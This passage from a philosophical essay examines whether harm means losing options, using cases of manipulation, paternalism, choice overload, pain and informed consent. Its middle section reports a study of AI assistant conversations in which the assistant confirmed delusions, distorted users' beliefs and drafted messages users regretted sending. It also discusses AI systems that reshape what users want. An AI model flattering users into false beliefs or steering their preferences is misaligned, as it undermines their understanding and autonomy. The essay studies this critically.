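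A theorist who defines valid consent by the options available when someone says yes can therefore claim considerable public support. But Sommers's respondents didn't say whether the lies harmed anyone, and most of them could consistently think that a couple who bought a termite-infested house both consented and suffered harm. Anyone whose definition of harm excludes consensual losses can't hold both views. Sommers objects to the popular view because it applies a fixed standard of what is important, when the point of consent is to let people decide that for themselves.

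### Is deliberating an option?

A defender of the option-based definition could say that the adviser did take away the client's option to think the decision over calmly. That would be true if he had put a sedative in her tea, because she couldn't have compared the alternatives however much she wanted to. Getting her signature in that state would be like taking the money from her handbag.

In the original case, though, she could have thought it over if she had chosen to. The adviser succeeded because she didn't. In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022) studied the difference between having this ability and using it. They point out that a person may be able to multiply 24 by 7 but guess the answer anyway.

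In the first experiment, 364 people each read one of nine stories about surgery, sex or a police search. In one set, Marvin agrees to an ankle operation his doctor offers him. In one version he first thinks carefully about the risks and what he wants, in another he is able to do so but agrees without thinking, and in the last he is incapable of such thinking. People were less likely to accept his consent as valid if he lacked the ability, but not if he had it and didn't use it. A second experiment had the same result even when the decision was irrational and didn't reflect what the person really wanted. In a third experiment, the person's abilities also affected what respondents thought other people were entitled or obliged to do afterwards.

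Demaree-Cotton and Sommers intentionally left out interference by others, so nobody flatters or frightens Marvin into his hasty decision. People might judge him differently if the doctor had. But the study's results don't support the idea that the client's consent was invalid just because she didn't deliberate.

A more promising reply is that the adviser made it harder for her to choose well, and that options are worth less to people who are likely to misuse them. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power works this way, because it depends on how likely people are to achieve each goal they might have, given the mistakes they make. Suppose the client might want either to keep her money within reach or to invest it for the long term, and that she would normally have a 90 per cent chance of doing whichever she wanted. With ζ = 2, her power is

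log₂(0.9² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.70 bits.

If the adviser's stories cut her chance of keeping the money within reach, when that is what she wants, to 30 per cent, and raise her chance of investing it to 95 per cent, her power falls to

log₂(0.3² + 0.95²) ≈ −0.01 bits.

The adviser has reduced the client's power by about 0.7 bits before she signs anything. This version of the definition can therefore count manipulation as harm when it leads people to act against goals they already have. It would also count a noisy shop that makes customers choose carelessly as harmful, which seems acceptable if the harm is small. But if the adviser changes the client's goals so that she wants to lock her money away, each goal may remain as achievable as before, in which case the measure won't register any loss.

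### Options a person can see

Another possible repair is to count only the options a person can see. The victim of the toy gun could have kept both her money and her life, but that option was no use to her because she couldn't see it. Under this definition, the bluffing mugger reduces her options just as an armed one would.

The repair also covers concealment. Suppose the client is choosing between her savings account, government bonds and the fund, and would learn about the bonds only from the adviser's file. If he removes the page about them, she sees two options instead of three. If we measure her visible options in the same way as empowerment, she loses 0.58 bits.

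In the original case, however, the client knows about all three options. The adviser has made two of them look frightening, and the definition could count that as a loss only by excluding options that don't seem worth taking. Honest persuasion would then be harmful too, because a friend who shows her that the fund is a bad investment makes it seem not worth taking, just as the adviser did with the savings account.

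Visible options can also be imaginary. If the adviser invents a fund with guaranteed returns of 20 per cent, the client sees one more option. A definition based on what she sees would count this as a gain, at least until she tried to invest, so it must also require that options be real. Even then, as Wall notes in *Autonomy and Options*, choosing among options that seem worthwhile makes people autonomous only if their will is their own, and it is doubtful whether the client's is.

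### Independence from other people

Wall supports this condition by imagining someone with ideal psychological capacities whose surroundings are controlled by another person, who steers how those capacities are used. The person reasons well and endorses the conclusions, but isn't living on their own terms. Wall reports that many philosophers therefore require independence from others for autonomy, as Raz did.

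If harm includes any loss of independence, the adviser harms the client as soon as he begins to manipulate her, whether or not she signs. He also harms her when he frightens her out of visiting her sister. This account handles the cases better than looking for an option she has lost. But independence isn't an option, since it concerns how a person chooses, not what she can choose from. The definition now has two parts, and anyone who adopts it has given up the idea that harm consists in reducing options.

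Independence is also difficult to define. Everyone's choices depend on other people, and the client went to an adviser because she wanted him to influence her. A definition has to distinguish his late-night stories from a frank warning about inflation, which might frighten her just as much. One test is whether the influence makes her fear match the actual danger. By that test, his true stories are manipulative because he chose them to make bank failures seem far more likely than they are. The test is less useful for flattery, or for influence over what people value, because there may be no fact for their feelings to match. If we instead define manipulation as wrongful influence, the definition of harm again depends on an account of what people owe each other.

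Manipulation can also help the person manipulated. Suppose the adviser uses the same stories and compliments to get the client to pay off a credit card that charges 30 per cent interest. Afterwards she has more money and more options. On the two-part definition he has still harmed her in one respect, and a theorist who thinks that autonomy is part of welfare can agree. A hedonist would count only the weeks of worry as harm and would say that the manipulation itself at most wronged her.

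### Manipulation without closed options in conversations with an AI system

People increasingly ask AI assistants about their money, relationships and health. An assistant usually can't remove any of their options, but it can affect how they decide. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations with Claude for this effect. Claude is made by Anthropic, where two of the paper's four authors work. The paper calls people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

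Sharma and colleagues' definition is nearly the reverse of an option-based one. A prisoner who can do very little isn't disempowered in their sense if he understands his situation and acts on his values, but a millionaire who believes a flatterer may be badly disempowered. They say that their definition "concerns outcomes, not capacities", and they don't count the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has a satellite navigation system is therefore not disempowered. The adviser's client is disempowered as soon as she comes to believe that her bank is about to fail.

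Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One language model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. Because a transcript rarely shows what a person values, they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as when Claude confirmed a delusion or a user kept asking it who was right in a quarrel. Severe potential for distorting beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Severe potential for distorting value judgements or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

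Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

Some users also showed signs of having actually been affected. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In 0.018 per cent, they had acted in ways that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These users could have written their own message or sent none.

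In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, users gave favourable ratings more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also did so when they had adopted false beliefs, but less often than average when they had acted against their values. This may be because people notice when they regret sending a message but not when they have come to believe something false. A favourable rating is therefore poor evidence that a user wasn't manipulated.

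The rates are rough because they come from one company's assistant, the models that rated the conversations sometimes made mistakes, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't follow people from one conversation to the next. The figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, since they leave out anyone who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it again. The figures for potential disempowerment may include many people who came to no harm, since it can be sensible to let someone else draft a difficult letter. Potential disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may partly reflect changes in which users gave ratings or what they were willing to discuss.

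### Steering what people want

Such steering can leave a person's empowerment unchanged. Suppose the client could put her savings to any of eight uses, and whichever she chose would certainly happen. Her empowerment over the money is 3 bits. If the adviser makes her so eager to buy into the fund that she is certain to do it, her empowerment is still 3 bits until she signs, because it is calculated as the maximum over everything she could do, regardless of what she wants. Her effective empowerment, which depends on how she actually behaves, falls to zero. But it would also be zero if she had chosen the fund after careful thought, so we can't identify the manipulation from either version of the measure.

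Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that empowerment "cannot be evaluated solely over external states". They discuss AI systems that people use for long periods, such as companions and recommendation services, which affect what people want. A system that aims only to satisfy people's preferences can succeed either by meeting those preferences or by changing them to match what it provides. Kanwal and Tran therefore model a person's preferences and beliefs as changing with the rest of the world, partly in response to what the system does and how it presents choices.

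They propose several limits on such influence. One compares the preferences a person would be expected to have at time t under the system's policy π with those expected under a baseline policy π₀:

d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]) ≤ δ.

Here θₜ stands for the person's preferences, E for an expected value, d for a measure of distance and δ for the largest permitted difference. Another limit applies to the total difference over time. The baseline might be a system that interferes as little as possible or, for a teaching program, a human tutor.

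This limits how much a person's preferences change, which isn't the same as limiting manipulation. A teacher who gives a pupil a lifelong love of music may change the pupil's preferences enormously, while the adviser may need only a small push on the right evening to manipulate someone. Kanwal and Tran don't think influence is bad in itself, and they accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when, for example, someone's existing preferences come from addiction.

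Another of their limits forbids a system from making people more mistaken about facts that affect their preferences. That would rule out the adviser's stories if they made the client overestimate the danger to her bank, but it wouldn't rule out flattery that made her value his approval more than her daughter's flat, as long as she had the facts right.

They also suggest judging what happened by the preferences a person has at the end. This would protect a client who regrets signing the next morning. But if the adviser has manipulated her thoroughly, she will be proud of her decision and grateful to him. Most of the people whom Sharma and colleagues found acting on false beliefs hadn't come to regret it either. To say that the adviser harmed a client who is still grateful, a theorist has to look at how she came to be grateful or at what happened to her savings.

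## Constraints that help and options that hurt

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. When the song begins, he orders them to let him go, and they tie him tighter. While the song lasts, he can do almost nothing, but he is better off than a sailor who is free to go to the Sirens.

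Other people sometimes take away our options for our own good. Legislators require drivers to wear seat belts, and a woman may lock away her flatmate's pills during a crisis. An option can also make someone worse off even if she never takes it. These cases are awkward for a definition of harm as the reduction of someone's options, because the people in them seem better off with fewer options.

### Binding oneself

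On the plain option view, the crew do Ulysses no harm because he consented. But he withdrew his consent when the song began, so the theorist has to explain why his earlier order counts for more than his later one. The natural explanation is that the song had overwhelmed his judgement, but then whether the crew harm him depends on what makes consent valid.

An option theorist has a better explanation, which doesn't depend on consent. Options are complete alternatives, so we can describe them as plans for the whole voyage. Without the ropes, Ulysses could plug his ears and get home, or hear the song and die. The ropes let him hear the song and get home, a plan he could not otherwise have carried out. They would add no option for a sailor who could resist the song unaided.

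Marriage can work in a similar way, because the vow removes some options but makes possible others that depend on trust. A woman who expects her husband to stay can give up her job to look after their children, or follow him to another city. These plans would be much riskier if either of them could leave without consequences.

Some commitments remove far more options than they create. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, discusses Mill's view that Mormon women entered polygamous marriages freely and that the marriages then left them unfree. Wall notes that the wives' lives count as autonomous if it is enough to have autonomously chosen them, but not if people must go on making their own decisions about how to live. He prefers the stricter requirement because it accounts for what the wives lose later. He adds that it must allow binding commitments, since making them is an important way of living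 on one's own terms. An egalitarian marriage also removes options, but it leaves both partners with enough.

A definition of harm that exempts every loss people consent to has to treat the two marriages alike. Someone who follows Wall can say that the polygamous marriage harms the wives in one respect even though they agreed to it. Whether anyone may forbid the marriage because of that harm is a separate question. Mill strongly disapproved of Mormon polygamy, but he thought outsiders shouldn't suppress it by force as long as dissatisfied members were free to leave.

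### Preserving options over a lifetime

A seat belt law removes an option without each driver's consent, so it seems to count as harm under the definition. The best reply is that the law preserves more options over a lifetime than it removes. A driver can no longer legally travel unbelted, but an unbelted driver who hits a tree may lose every other option he has.

Wall reasons similarly about autonomy. The best set of options for someone now may include ways to damage their capacity to choose later. He concludes that we should generally favour a worse set now if it makes the person's life as a whole more autonomous. He admits that this calculation is daunting and that in practice we must rely on rough judgements.

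A simplified case shows how the reply works. A man who gambles has a month's wages in his account on Friday evening, and his brother takes his bank card without asking and returns it the next day. With the card, the man could spend the evening in five ways, one of which is betting all his money. The other four cost nothing. If he keeps his wages he can do any of 20 things during the month, but if he loses them he can do only 2. There is a 60 per cent chance that he will bet if he can, and he always loses. The number of options he can expect, counting the evening and the month together, is

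with the card: 5 + (0.4 × 20) + (0.6 × 2) = 14.2

without the card: 4 + 20 = 24.

Taking the card leaves him with more options, so the reply succeeds.

Now suppose that he has only £40 and that the only thing he could spend it on tomorrow is a ticket to his daughter's play. If he keeps the money he can go to the play or stay at home. If he loses it he can only stay at home. The totals are now

with the card: 5 + (0.4 × 2) + (0.6 × 1) = 6.4

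without the card: 4 + 2 = 6.

By this count the man's brother has harmed him, although the brother probably saved him from missing the play. The reply fails because the man stood to lose only one option, though an important one. A theorist could give the play more weight, but the constraint would then help him because the play is good for him, whether or not the constraint left him with more options.

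By the same arithmetic, some constraints that seem harmful can also count as beneficial. Suppose a climber has a 1 per cent chance of dying this season, and would have 1,000 options in later years if she lived. Her sister hides her boots, which removes one option and saves ten on average. But if the climber has built her life around climbing, it is what Wall calls a vital option, one she must have to live the life she has chosen, and her sister has seriously harmed her by removing it.

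Even when the lifetime reply succeeds, it depends on someone's prediction of how people will behave. The gambler could have kept his card, stayed at home and still had his wages for the month. If we count complete plans for the evening and the month, he has (4 × 20) + 2 = 82 with the card and 4 × 20 = 80 without it, and the 82 include all of the 80. His brother helps him only because he would probably have chosen badly. Similarly, a driver can wear a seat belt without a law requiring it. Removing an option adds nothing to what people could do if they chose, unless, like Ulysses, they could not carry out the better plan unaided. The reply therefore counts the options people are likely to end up with.

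A theorist might avoid this by denying that the gambler fully has the option of keeping his card and staying at home. *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote 2021) proposes measures of freedom on which an opportunity can be more or less accessible to someone, depending on how capable they are of realising it. On such a measure, taking away the gambler's card might make him freer by making a quiet evening more accessible. But the measure would also tend to justify interfering more with weak-willed people than with strong-willed ones, and we would still have to estimate how weak a person's will is.

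### When it is worse to have the option

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why negotiators often gain by limiting their own options. Suppose a union leader has no authority to accept a pay cut, and the employer can't afford a strike. The employer will have to settle at the present rate of pay. If the members vote to let their leader accept a cut, the employer can hold out for one. The leader then has to choose between a cut and a strike, both worse for her than the settlement she would have reached without the extra authority.

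Schelling explained the secret ballot similarly. A voter who can't prove how he voted can't sell his vote, and nobody can effectively threaten him into voting a certain way. The secrecy has to be compulsory, because if voters were allowed to show their ballots, someone could force them to.

Schelling also imagined a kidnapper who would like to release his captive but fears that the captive will go to the police. The captive would gladly promise to keep quiet, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. Schelling suggested that the captive might confess to a disgraceful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who could then blackmail him if he talked. The captive was in danger because he could inform on the kidnapper freely, so he is safer without that option.

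An option theorist can accept all of this. The extra option changes how other people behave, and their behaviour takes away something the person wanted more. After the vote, the union leader can no longer get a settlement at the present rate of pay. If we weight options by their worth, she has lost more than she gained. These cases are even consistent with the axiom that adding options never makes freedom less valuable, because the axiom assumes that the original options remain.

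The philosopher Gerald Dworkin described in *Is More Choice Better Than Less?* (1982) how extra options can hurt a person even without an opponent. Making a decision takes time and information and can be distressing. Having a choice also makes people answerable for what happens. Before prenatal testing, nobody could hold parents responsible for the birth of a child with a genetic condition. Once a test exists, declining it is a decision, and other people may ask the parents to defend it. Dworkin concluded that even a rational person may sometimes prefer fewer choices.

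David Velleman applied this idea to euthanasia in *Against the Right to Die* (1992). He compared an offer of death to a dinner invitation. Once you invite me, I can accept or decline, but I can no longer be absent from your table without having decided to be. Likewise, a patient whose doctor offers her death can refuse it, but she can no longer go on living without having chosen to. If her relatives are exhausted from caring for her, she may feel that she owes them a reason for staying alive. She might accept because refusing has become so hard to justify. Velleman claims that the offer can make her worse off even if she then makes the best choice available. He accepted that death is sometimes best for a patient, but he opposed giving patients an established right to it.

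The option theorist might answer, as with the union leader, that the offer removes the option of living without having to decide whether to live. But an option is something a person could do or bring about if they chose to, and the patient never chose to be spared the decision. She has lost a condition she was in by default. If the theorist counts such conditions as options, almost anything a person might like to be true becomes an option, and the definition is no longer about choice. A welfare theorist can say that the offer harms this patient if it makes her last months worse, and that the same offer may benefit another patient who wants to die.

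People often know in advance that an enticing option, one they tend to take if they can, will lead them away from what they want to do. The Sirens are Wall's extreme example, and most enticing options are easier to resist. A novelist who works best without the internet may reasonably want a hotel room that doesn't have it. Adding the internet increases the number and variety of her options, but it may leave her less able to live on her own terms.

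Wall points out that people also have an interest in revising their plans. A new option may entice them to do so. Suppose a law student goes to a rehearsal with a friend and gives up law for the theatre. The rehearsal led her astray by the standards she had the week before, but she may have discovered what she cares about. So we can't identify harmful options just by asking which ones would upset a person's existing plans. Cote argues that an important part of freedom's value is the self-knowledge it gives us, which makes us better at evaluating and choosing, and someone who shields the student from every temptation deprives her of that self-knowledge.

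### Experiments with shorter lists

Whether people do better with fewer options is partly an empirical question. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who had to say which of 16 categories a distorted photograph belonged to. People working alone were right 76.0 per cent of the time, and an image-recognition program working alone was right 84.8 per cent of the time. The program then chose a shortlist for each photograph, and people had to pick from it. If the list contained the right answer, people were more likely to pick it when the list was shorter, unless the photographs were very easy.

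In another version, the shortlist ended with "Other", which let people give an answer that wasn't listed. People did better without this option at every competitive setting of the system, even though the program sometimes left the right answer off the list. They presumably chose "Other" too often when the right answer was listed.

A shortlist can raise average accuracy and still cause some mistakes. Suppose people correctly identify 76 out of 100 photographs on their own and 85 with a shortlist. The shortlist may have corrected nine mistakes and caused none, or corrected 20 and caused 11. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) tries to estimate how often a shortlist turns a right answer into a wrong one, which it counts as harm under the counterfactual comparative account.

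The method assumes that anyone who would find the right answer on a long list would also find it on a shorter list that contains it. Under this assumption, a shortlist does harm exactly when it leaves out the right answer and the person would have found that answer without the shortlist. Nobody can test the assumption directly, because it concerns what the same person would have done with a different list in otherwise identical circumstances. Under a weaker assumption that experiments can test, the method gives only upper and lower limits on the harm, and these are often far apart.

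Under the stronger assumption, an analysis of some of the answers from the earlier experiment and a separate collection of 32,431 answers from 145 people found that every system that narrowed people's choices did some harm. There was also a trade-off between harm and accuracy. The most accurate systems did harm in more than 1 per cent of cases, the limit set in the analysis. The people harmed were those who could have managed without help. On the plain option view, by contrast, a shortlist imposed without consent would harm everyone who had to use it, including those it saved from a mistake.

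Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, studied decisions that affect later ones. In their experiment, 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a game in which fire spreads through a forest of 100 squares. At each step, the player chose a burning square to put out. A trained program scored the burning squares, and players could choose only those that scored close enough to the best. With the best-performing limit, players did 29.65 per cent better than people with a free choice, on a measure based on how many squares caught fire. They also did 2.31 per cent better than the program playing alone, so leaving them some choice helped.

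Scores were better across the whole distribution, not just on average, but this doesn't show that the restriction helped every player. Some may still have lost squares they would have saved with a free choice, just as some people missed photographs they would have identified alone.

In both experiments, the researchers set a goal and could measure how well people achieved it, so the results are most relevant to cases like the gambler's, where nearly everyone, including the man himself on Saturday, agrees about what he should avoid. They are much less relevant to narrowing someone's choice of career or spouse, because there is no agreed measure for deciding which options to keep.

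### What people will pay for a longer menu

Le Lec and Tarroux (2020), in *On Attitudes to Choice*, measured how much people value having options. Participants had to spend 30 minutes online at the end of the session, and put a cash value on access to particular websites and to menus from which they would later pick one site. They valued a menu significantly less than the best site on it, and adding a worse site reduced its value further. A version of the paper in Le Lec's *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale* (2019) reports that most participants were averse to choice, while a third mildly preferred larger menus.

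Participants minded an extra site less if it was fairly good. This suggests that temptation isn't the whole explanation, since a good site should be more tempting than a dull one. Le Lec and Tarroux suggest that people may fear making a bad choice later, or may judge a menu as a whole instead of by the site they would choose from it. If people are right to expect mistakes, a longer menu makes them worse off on average, but if they are only judging the menu as a whole, they may undervalue a longer menu that would do them no harm.

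The result seems to conflict with the survey by Ferreira and colleagues, including Le Lec and Tarroux, in which respondents often preferred a longer list of hospitals even when its best hospital was no better. Ferreira and colleagues point out that the people valuing websites were limiting their own choices and could easily imagine choosing badly, while the survey respondents were judging limits that others had imposed on someone else. A person could therefore want a short menu for herself and, without contradiction, object when an insurer shortens somebody else's. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, in *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, found that attitudes also vary from menu to menu, depending on people's preferences among the items.

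Psychologists use the term "choice overload" for the idea that too many options make people less willing to choose, or less satisfied with what they choose. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of virtually zero, though the results varied considerably between studies. *Choice overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants and found that the effect depended on how complex the set of options was, how difficult the decision was, how uncertain people were about their preferences, and what they were trying to achieve. So adding options doesn't generally make people worse off, and someone who claims that a particular long menu is harmful needs to show what makes it hard to choose from.

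### No harm, or a harm outweighed

We can describe a helpful constraint, such as a seat belt law, in two ways. The law may do the driver no harm, because it takes away nothing worth having. Or losing the option may be a harm that the protection outweighs.

The claim that there is no harm is most convincing when the person would never want the option. Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a passer-by may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated to think properly. The woman who locks away her flatmate's pills during a crisis can appeal to this exception, but the climber's sister can't, because the climber knows the risks and has thought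 about them.

Anti-paternalists hold that people may not coerce competent adults for their own good. Some would accept that a helpful constraint does no harm but say that it still wrongs the person, as the stranger in Ripstein's example wrongs a homeowner by napping in the house. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help the option theorist, who hoped to explain why coercion is bad by what it prevents people from doing. If a constraint is harmless whenever it leaves the person better off, that explanation no longer covers successful paternalism, which anti-paternalists most want to criticise.

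If the constraint is a harm outweighed by its benefits, the person still has some ground for complaint. The gambler lost control of his money for an evening, even if he is glad about it on Saturday. This gives his brother a reason to look for something less restrictive, such as spending the evening with him. It also seems right that the brother should explain himself afterwards. A driver who wears a seat belt loses only a little comfort, so the harm is very small.

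The anti-paternalist now objects to weighing the harm against the benefit. If a large enough benefit can always outweigh the harm, then whoever is best at predicting what will benefit people has a case for running their lives. Mill's harm principle rules this out, however great the benefit. An option theorist could protect the climber by giving enormous weight to her vital options, but the climber might want the same protection for a hobby she took up last week. She objects to her sister making the decision, and a measure of lost options doesn't account for whose decision it was.

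Asking people in advance is one way around the dispute. Some casinos let gamblers put themselves on a list of people to turn away, which does for them roughly what the crew did for Ulysses. But the gambler in the example never asked his brother to take the card, and he might have refused if his brother had suggested it on Thursday. An anti-paternalist would say that the brother must leave the card alone, even if the brother is right about how the evening will end.

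## Pain without lost options, and lost choices without other loss

A policeman straps a suspect into a chair and passes an electric current through her hands for ten minutes. Then he gives her a drug that erases her memory of it. The current leaves no injury, and by the next morning she is as healthy, confident and free to do what she likes as she was before. Raz thought that harming people means diminishing their prospects. By that definition, the policeman has not harmed her.

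The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises objections of this kind by the legal philosophers John Stanton-Ife and Victor Tadros, which concern who can be harmed as well as pain. Animals are not autonomous on any standard account, and some people with severe mental disorders may lack the capacity for autonomy, yet others can obviously harm them.

A defender of prospect harm could treat the torture as Edwards treated the secret nap. If the police could torture people whenever they left no trace, everyone would have reason to fear them, and some people would stop reporting crimes or going to protests. A ban therefore protects people's prospects. But this argument leaves out the suspect's own complaint. It is even weaker for animals, because a law against burning cats may protect cat owners' prospects a little, but that is hardly the reason to have it.

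Patrick Devlin, an English judge who thought the law could enforce morality, held that cruelty to animals could be a crime simply because it was immoral. H. L. A. Hart, who defended a modified harm principle, relied on the animals' suffering instead. Prospect theorists can't use Hart's reason unless they count suffering as harm. If they adopt Devlin's, they allow the law to punish a wrong that harms nobody, which the harm principle rules out.

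### Does pain close options?

One could reply that severe pain does take options away, because it leaves no attention for anything else. For ten minutes the suspect can't plan her defence, say a prayer or remember a poem. On the plain option view, any reduction in options is a harm, however short, so this one would be too.

It gets the size of the harm wrong, though. Suppose the policeman had instead given her an injection that put her painlessly to sleep for the same ten minutes. She couldn't even have screamed or confessed, as a person in agony can, so she would have lost at least as many options as she did under torture. But anybody would prefer the sleep, and it would be perverse to say that the injection harmed her more. Shiffrin's account, which also appeals to the way pain commands attention, avoids this difficulty because it doesn't measure the harm by what else the sufferer could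 have done.

The same problem arises in the last hour of life. Suppose a nurse withholds a dying man's morphine out of dislike. He is too weak to move or speak and will die before he could do anything else, so the pain takes away few of his options, if any. It may interrupt his thoughts, but a dose that made him unconscious would stop them entirely, and that dose might be a kindness.

An option theorist has a better reply, which is that an option is a complete alternative, including any pain that comes with it. Before the policeman switched on the current, the suspect could sit quietly in comfort or recite a poem in comfort. Now she can do these things only in pain, if she can do them at all. Her former options are all gone, and worse ones have replaced them. If options count according to their worth, she has lost a great deal, and so has the dying man, even if he has only one option left.

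This gives the right answer, but choice contributes nothing to it. Suppose the suspect's options would be worth v₁, v₂ and so on without pain, and the pain lowers the worth of each by p. If we judge a set of options by its best member, the value of her options falls by

max(vᵢ) − max(vᵢ − p) = p.

The loss is p, which is how bad the pain is for her, however many options she has. A hedonist would measure the harm the same way without mentioning options.

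Another reply is that animals have options too. A dog in a yard can lie in the sun or in the shade, and empowerment applies to anything that can act and register the results. An option-based definition can therefore explain why keeping a dog on a short chain harms it. But if the owner burns the chained dog with a cigarette and the skin heals, the dog can do everything it could do before. The definition misses the burning, which is a clearer example of cruelty than the chain.

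The same problem arises when a doctor resets a baby's dislocated elbow without pain relief because the drugs are at the other end of the ward. The baby will still grow up with as many options as any other child. A theorist also cannot appeal to the future options of an adult whose cognitive disability is so severe that she will never choose between alternatives. As we saw, capability theorists turn to functionings for such people, so they explain the harm by how well those people's lives go.

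Harm could also be defined as either reducing someone's options or making them suffer. This handles all these cases, and might be enough for someone drafting a criminal code. But a theory of harm should explain what harms have in common. The natural answer is that suffering and losing options are both bad for the victim, which makes harm a loss of welfare and lost options one form of it. Anyone who rejects that answer still needs a way to compare the two kinds of harm, for example when a painful operation restores the use of a patient's legs.

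### What living things need

McLeod and colleagues base harm on needs. They are mainly interested in absolute needs, which are needs that a living thing has and cannot give up. A hunger striker can refuse food, but she goes on needing it. A murderer's need for a weapon isn't absolute, because he could abandon the murder. On their definition, an agent harms a living thing if the agent's conduct does either of the following:

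1. It causes or prolongs damage to the living thing itself that stops it from developing a power to meet its needs, or that removes, suspends or weakens such a power.
2. It causes or prolongs conditions in the environment that interfere with developing such powers or using them fully.

For humans, the second clause also protects the abilities to judge what is just and to form a conception of a good life, two powers that McLeod and colleagues take from John Rawls.

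They illustrate the needs-based definition with a jaguar. A broken tooth or a virus harms it by making it less able to hunt. A jaguar in a zoo may be in perfect health and probably eats more regularly than a wild one, but captivity typically harms it under the second clause, because it can't use its power to hunt. An option theorist would say much the same about the cage. But the needs-based definition doesn't require the victim to choose anything, so it also applies to a baby, a man with advanced dementia and a tree.

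The needs-based definition also handles some cases that are problems for rival accounts. Someone who stops an ambulance from reaching an injured man harms him, because his injuries disable him for longer. An account that compared his condition only with what it was just before would not count this as harm, since he is no worse off than he was. The counterfactual comparative account does count it, but failures to benefit are a problem for that account. On the needs-based definition, failing to help someone doesn't in itself damage that person's powers, so Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs instead of giving them to him.

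Pain is a harder case. McLeod and colleagues treat it as a symptom that usually, but not always, indicates that something is wrong with an organism. They accept that a mild, brief pain is bad in itself, but deny that it is harmful if it doesn't interfere with a power to meet needs. This is easy to accept for a stubbed toe, but harder for torture. The torture may count as harmful because the suspect can't feed herself or escape danger while it lasts, but she couldn't do so in a drugged sleep either. Like the reply about attention, the definition therefore doesn't explain why the torture is a much greater harm than the sleep.

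McLeod and colleagues do say that welfare may have a subjective side in conscious beings, and that not everything bad for someone is a harm. They could therefore hold that the torture is terrible for the suspect in ways that go beyond harm, but then the definition omits most of what she would complain about. The definition is also narrow in how it treats property. They describe vandalising people's property as a way of wronging them other than by harming them, and would presumably have to say the same about stealing a thousand dollars from a billionaire, who can meet his needs just as well afterwards.

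### Death when it is welcome

McLeod and colleagues also think a general account of harm should be neutral about whether death itself, as opposed to the manner of dying, harms an organism. Most philosophers who think death itself is harmful explain the harm much as the counterfactual comparative account does, so they don't think death harms a patient whose remaining life would have been bad enough.

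*Death's Distinctive Harm* accepts that suicide can be rational and euthanasia justifiable, but argues that death harms people even in these cases. Some of the harm depends on what life would have offered. The rest is unavoidable, because death restricts the autonomy of anyone who dies. This restriction affects the person while she is still alive, a claim meant to answer Epicurus's argument that death can't harm us because we no longer exist when it comes.

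A person's death can limit her options before it happens. If a woman will die on Thursday, then on Monday she already cannot finish anything that would take until Saturday, whether or not she knows it. An option theorist could use this to argue that DeGrazia and Millum's terminally ill patient, who wants to die, suffers a pro tanto harm even if his death is best for him overall.

But it is unclear how much such a patient loses. If he had only a fortnight left and would have refused every option in it, those options are much like the prisoner's option of asking for execution. Keeping him alive would also take away his choice of how his life ends, which may matter more to his autonomy than anything he could have done in the fortnight. The argument is more convincing for a patient who dies wanting to finish a half-written book. The restriction is therefore a serious loss for some people and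 a trivial one for others, so the fact that it is unavoidable does little to show that it matters. The restriction also doesn't explain the harm of killing a cat, if cats have no autonomy.

### Choices that patients never made

The torture is strong evidence that a person can be harmed without losing any significant options. To test whether losing a choice is enough for harm, we need someone who loses a choice and nothing else. Suppose a surgeon doesn't mention a small risk. The patient agrees to the operation, it goes well, and she would have agreed even if he had told her. Courts in Britain and Israel have decided several similar cases, though none is identical.

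In *Daaka v. Carmel Hospital* (1999), Israel's Supreme Court considered the case of a woman who had gone into hospital for an operation on her left leg. Two days later, when she was already sedated and on the operating table, staff asked her to sign a consent form for a biopsy on her right shoulder, where doctors suspected a growth. She signed. The biopsy found no cancer, but her shoulder remained stiff, which left her with a 35 per cent disability.

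The majority held that the doctors had performed the biopsy properly but had negligently failed to get her informed consent. The majority also thought she would almost certainly have agreed to the biopsy if the doctors had explained it beforehand. The court therefore awarded her nothing for her shoulder but did award damages for the violation of her autonomy, which it treated as a separate kind of damage.

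Two of the judges disagreed about whether the patient would have refused. Justice Strasberg-Cohen thought the chance was 50 per cent, and would have given her half the damages for her shoulder as well as the award for autonomy. Justice Beinisch thought the patient would have refused, and would have compensated her fully for the shoulder. Beinisch wanted to award damages for lost autonomy only in rare cases, and did not think this was one.

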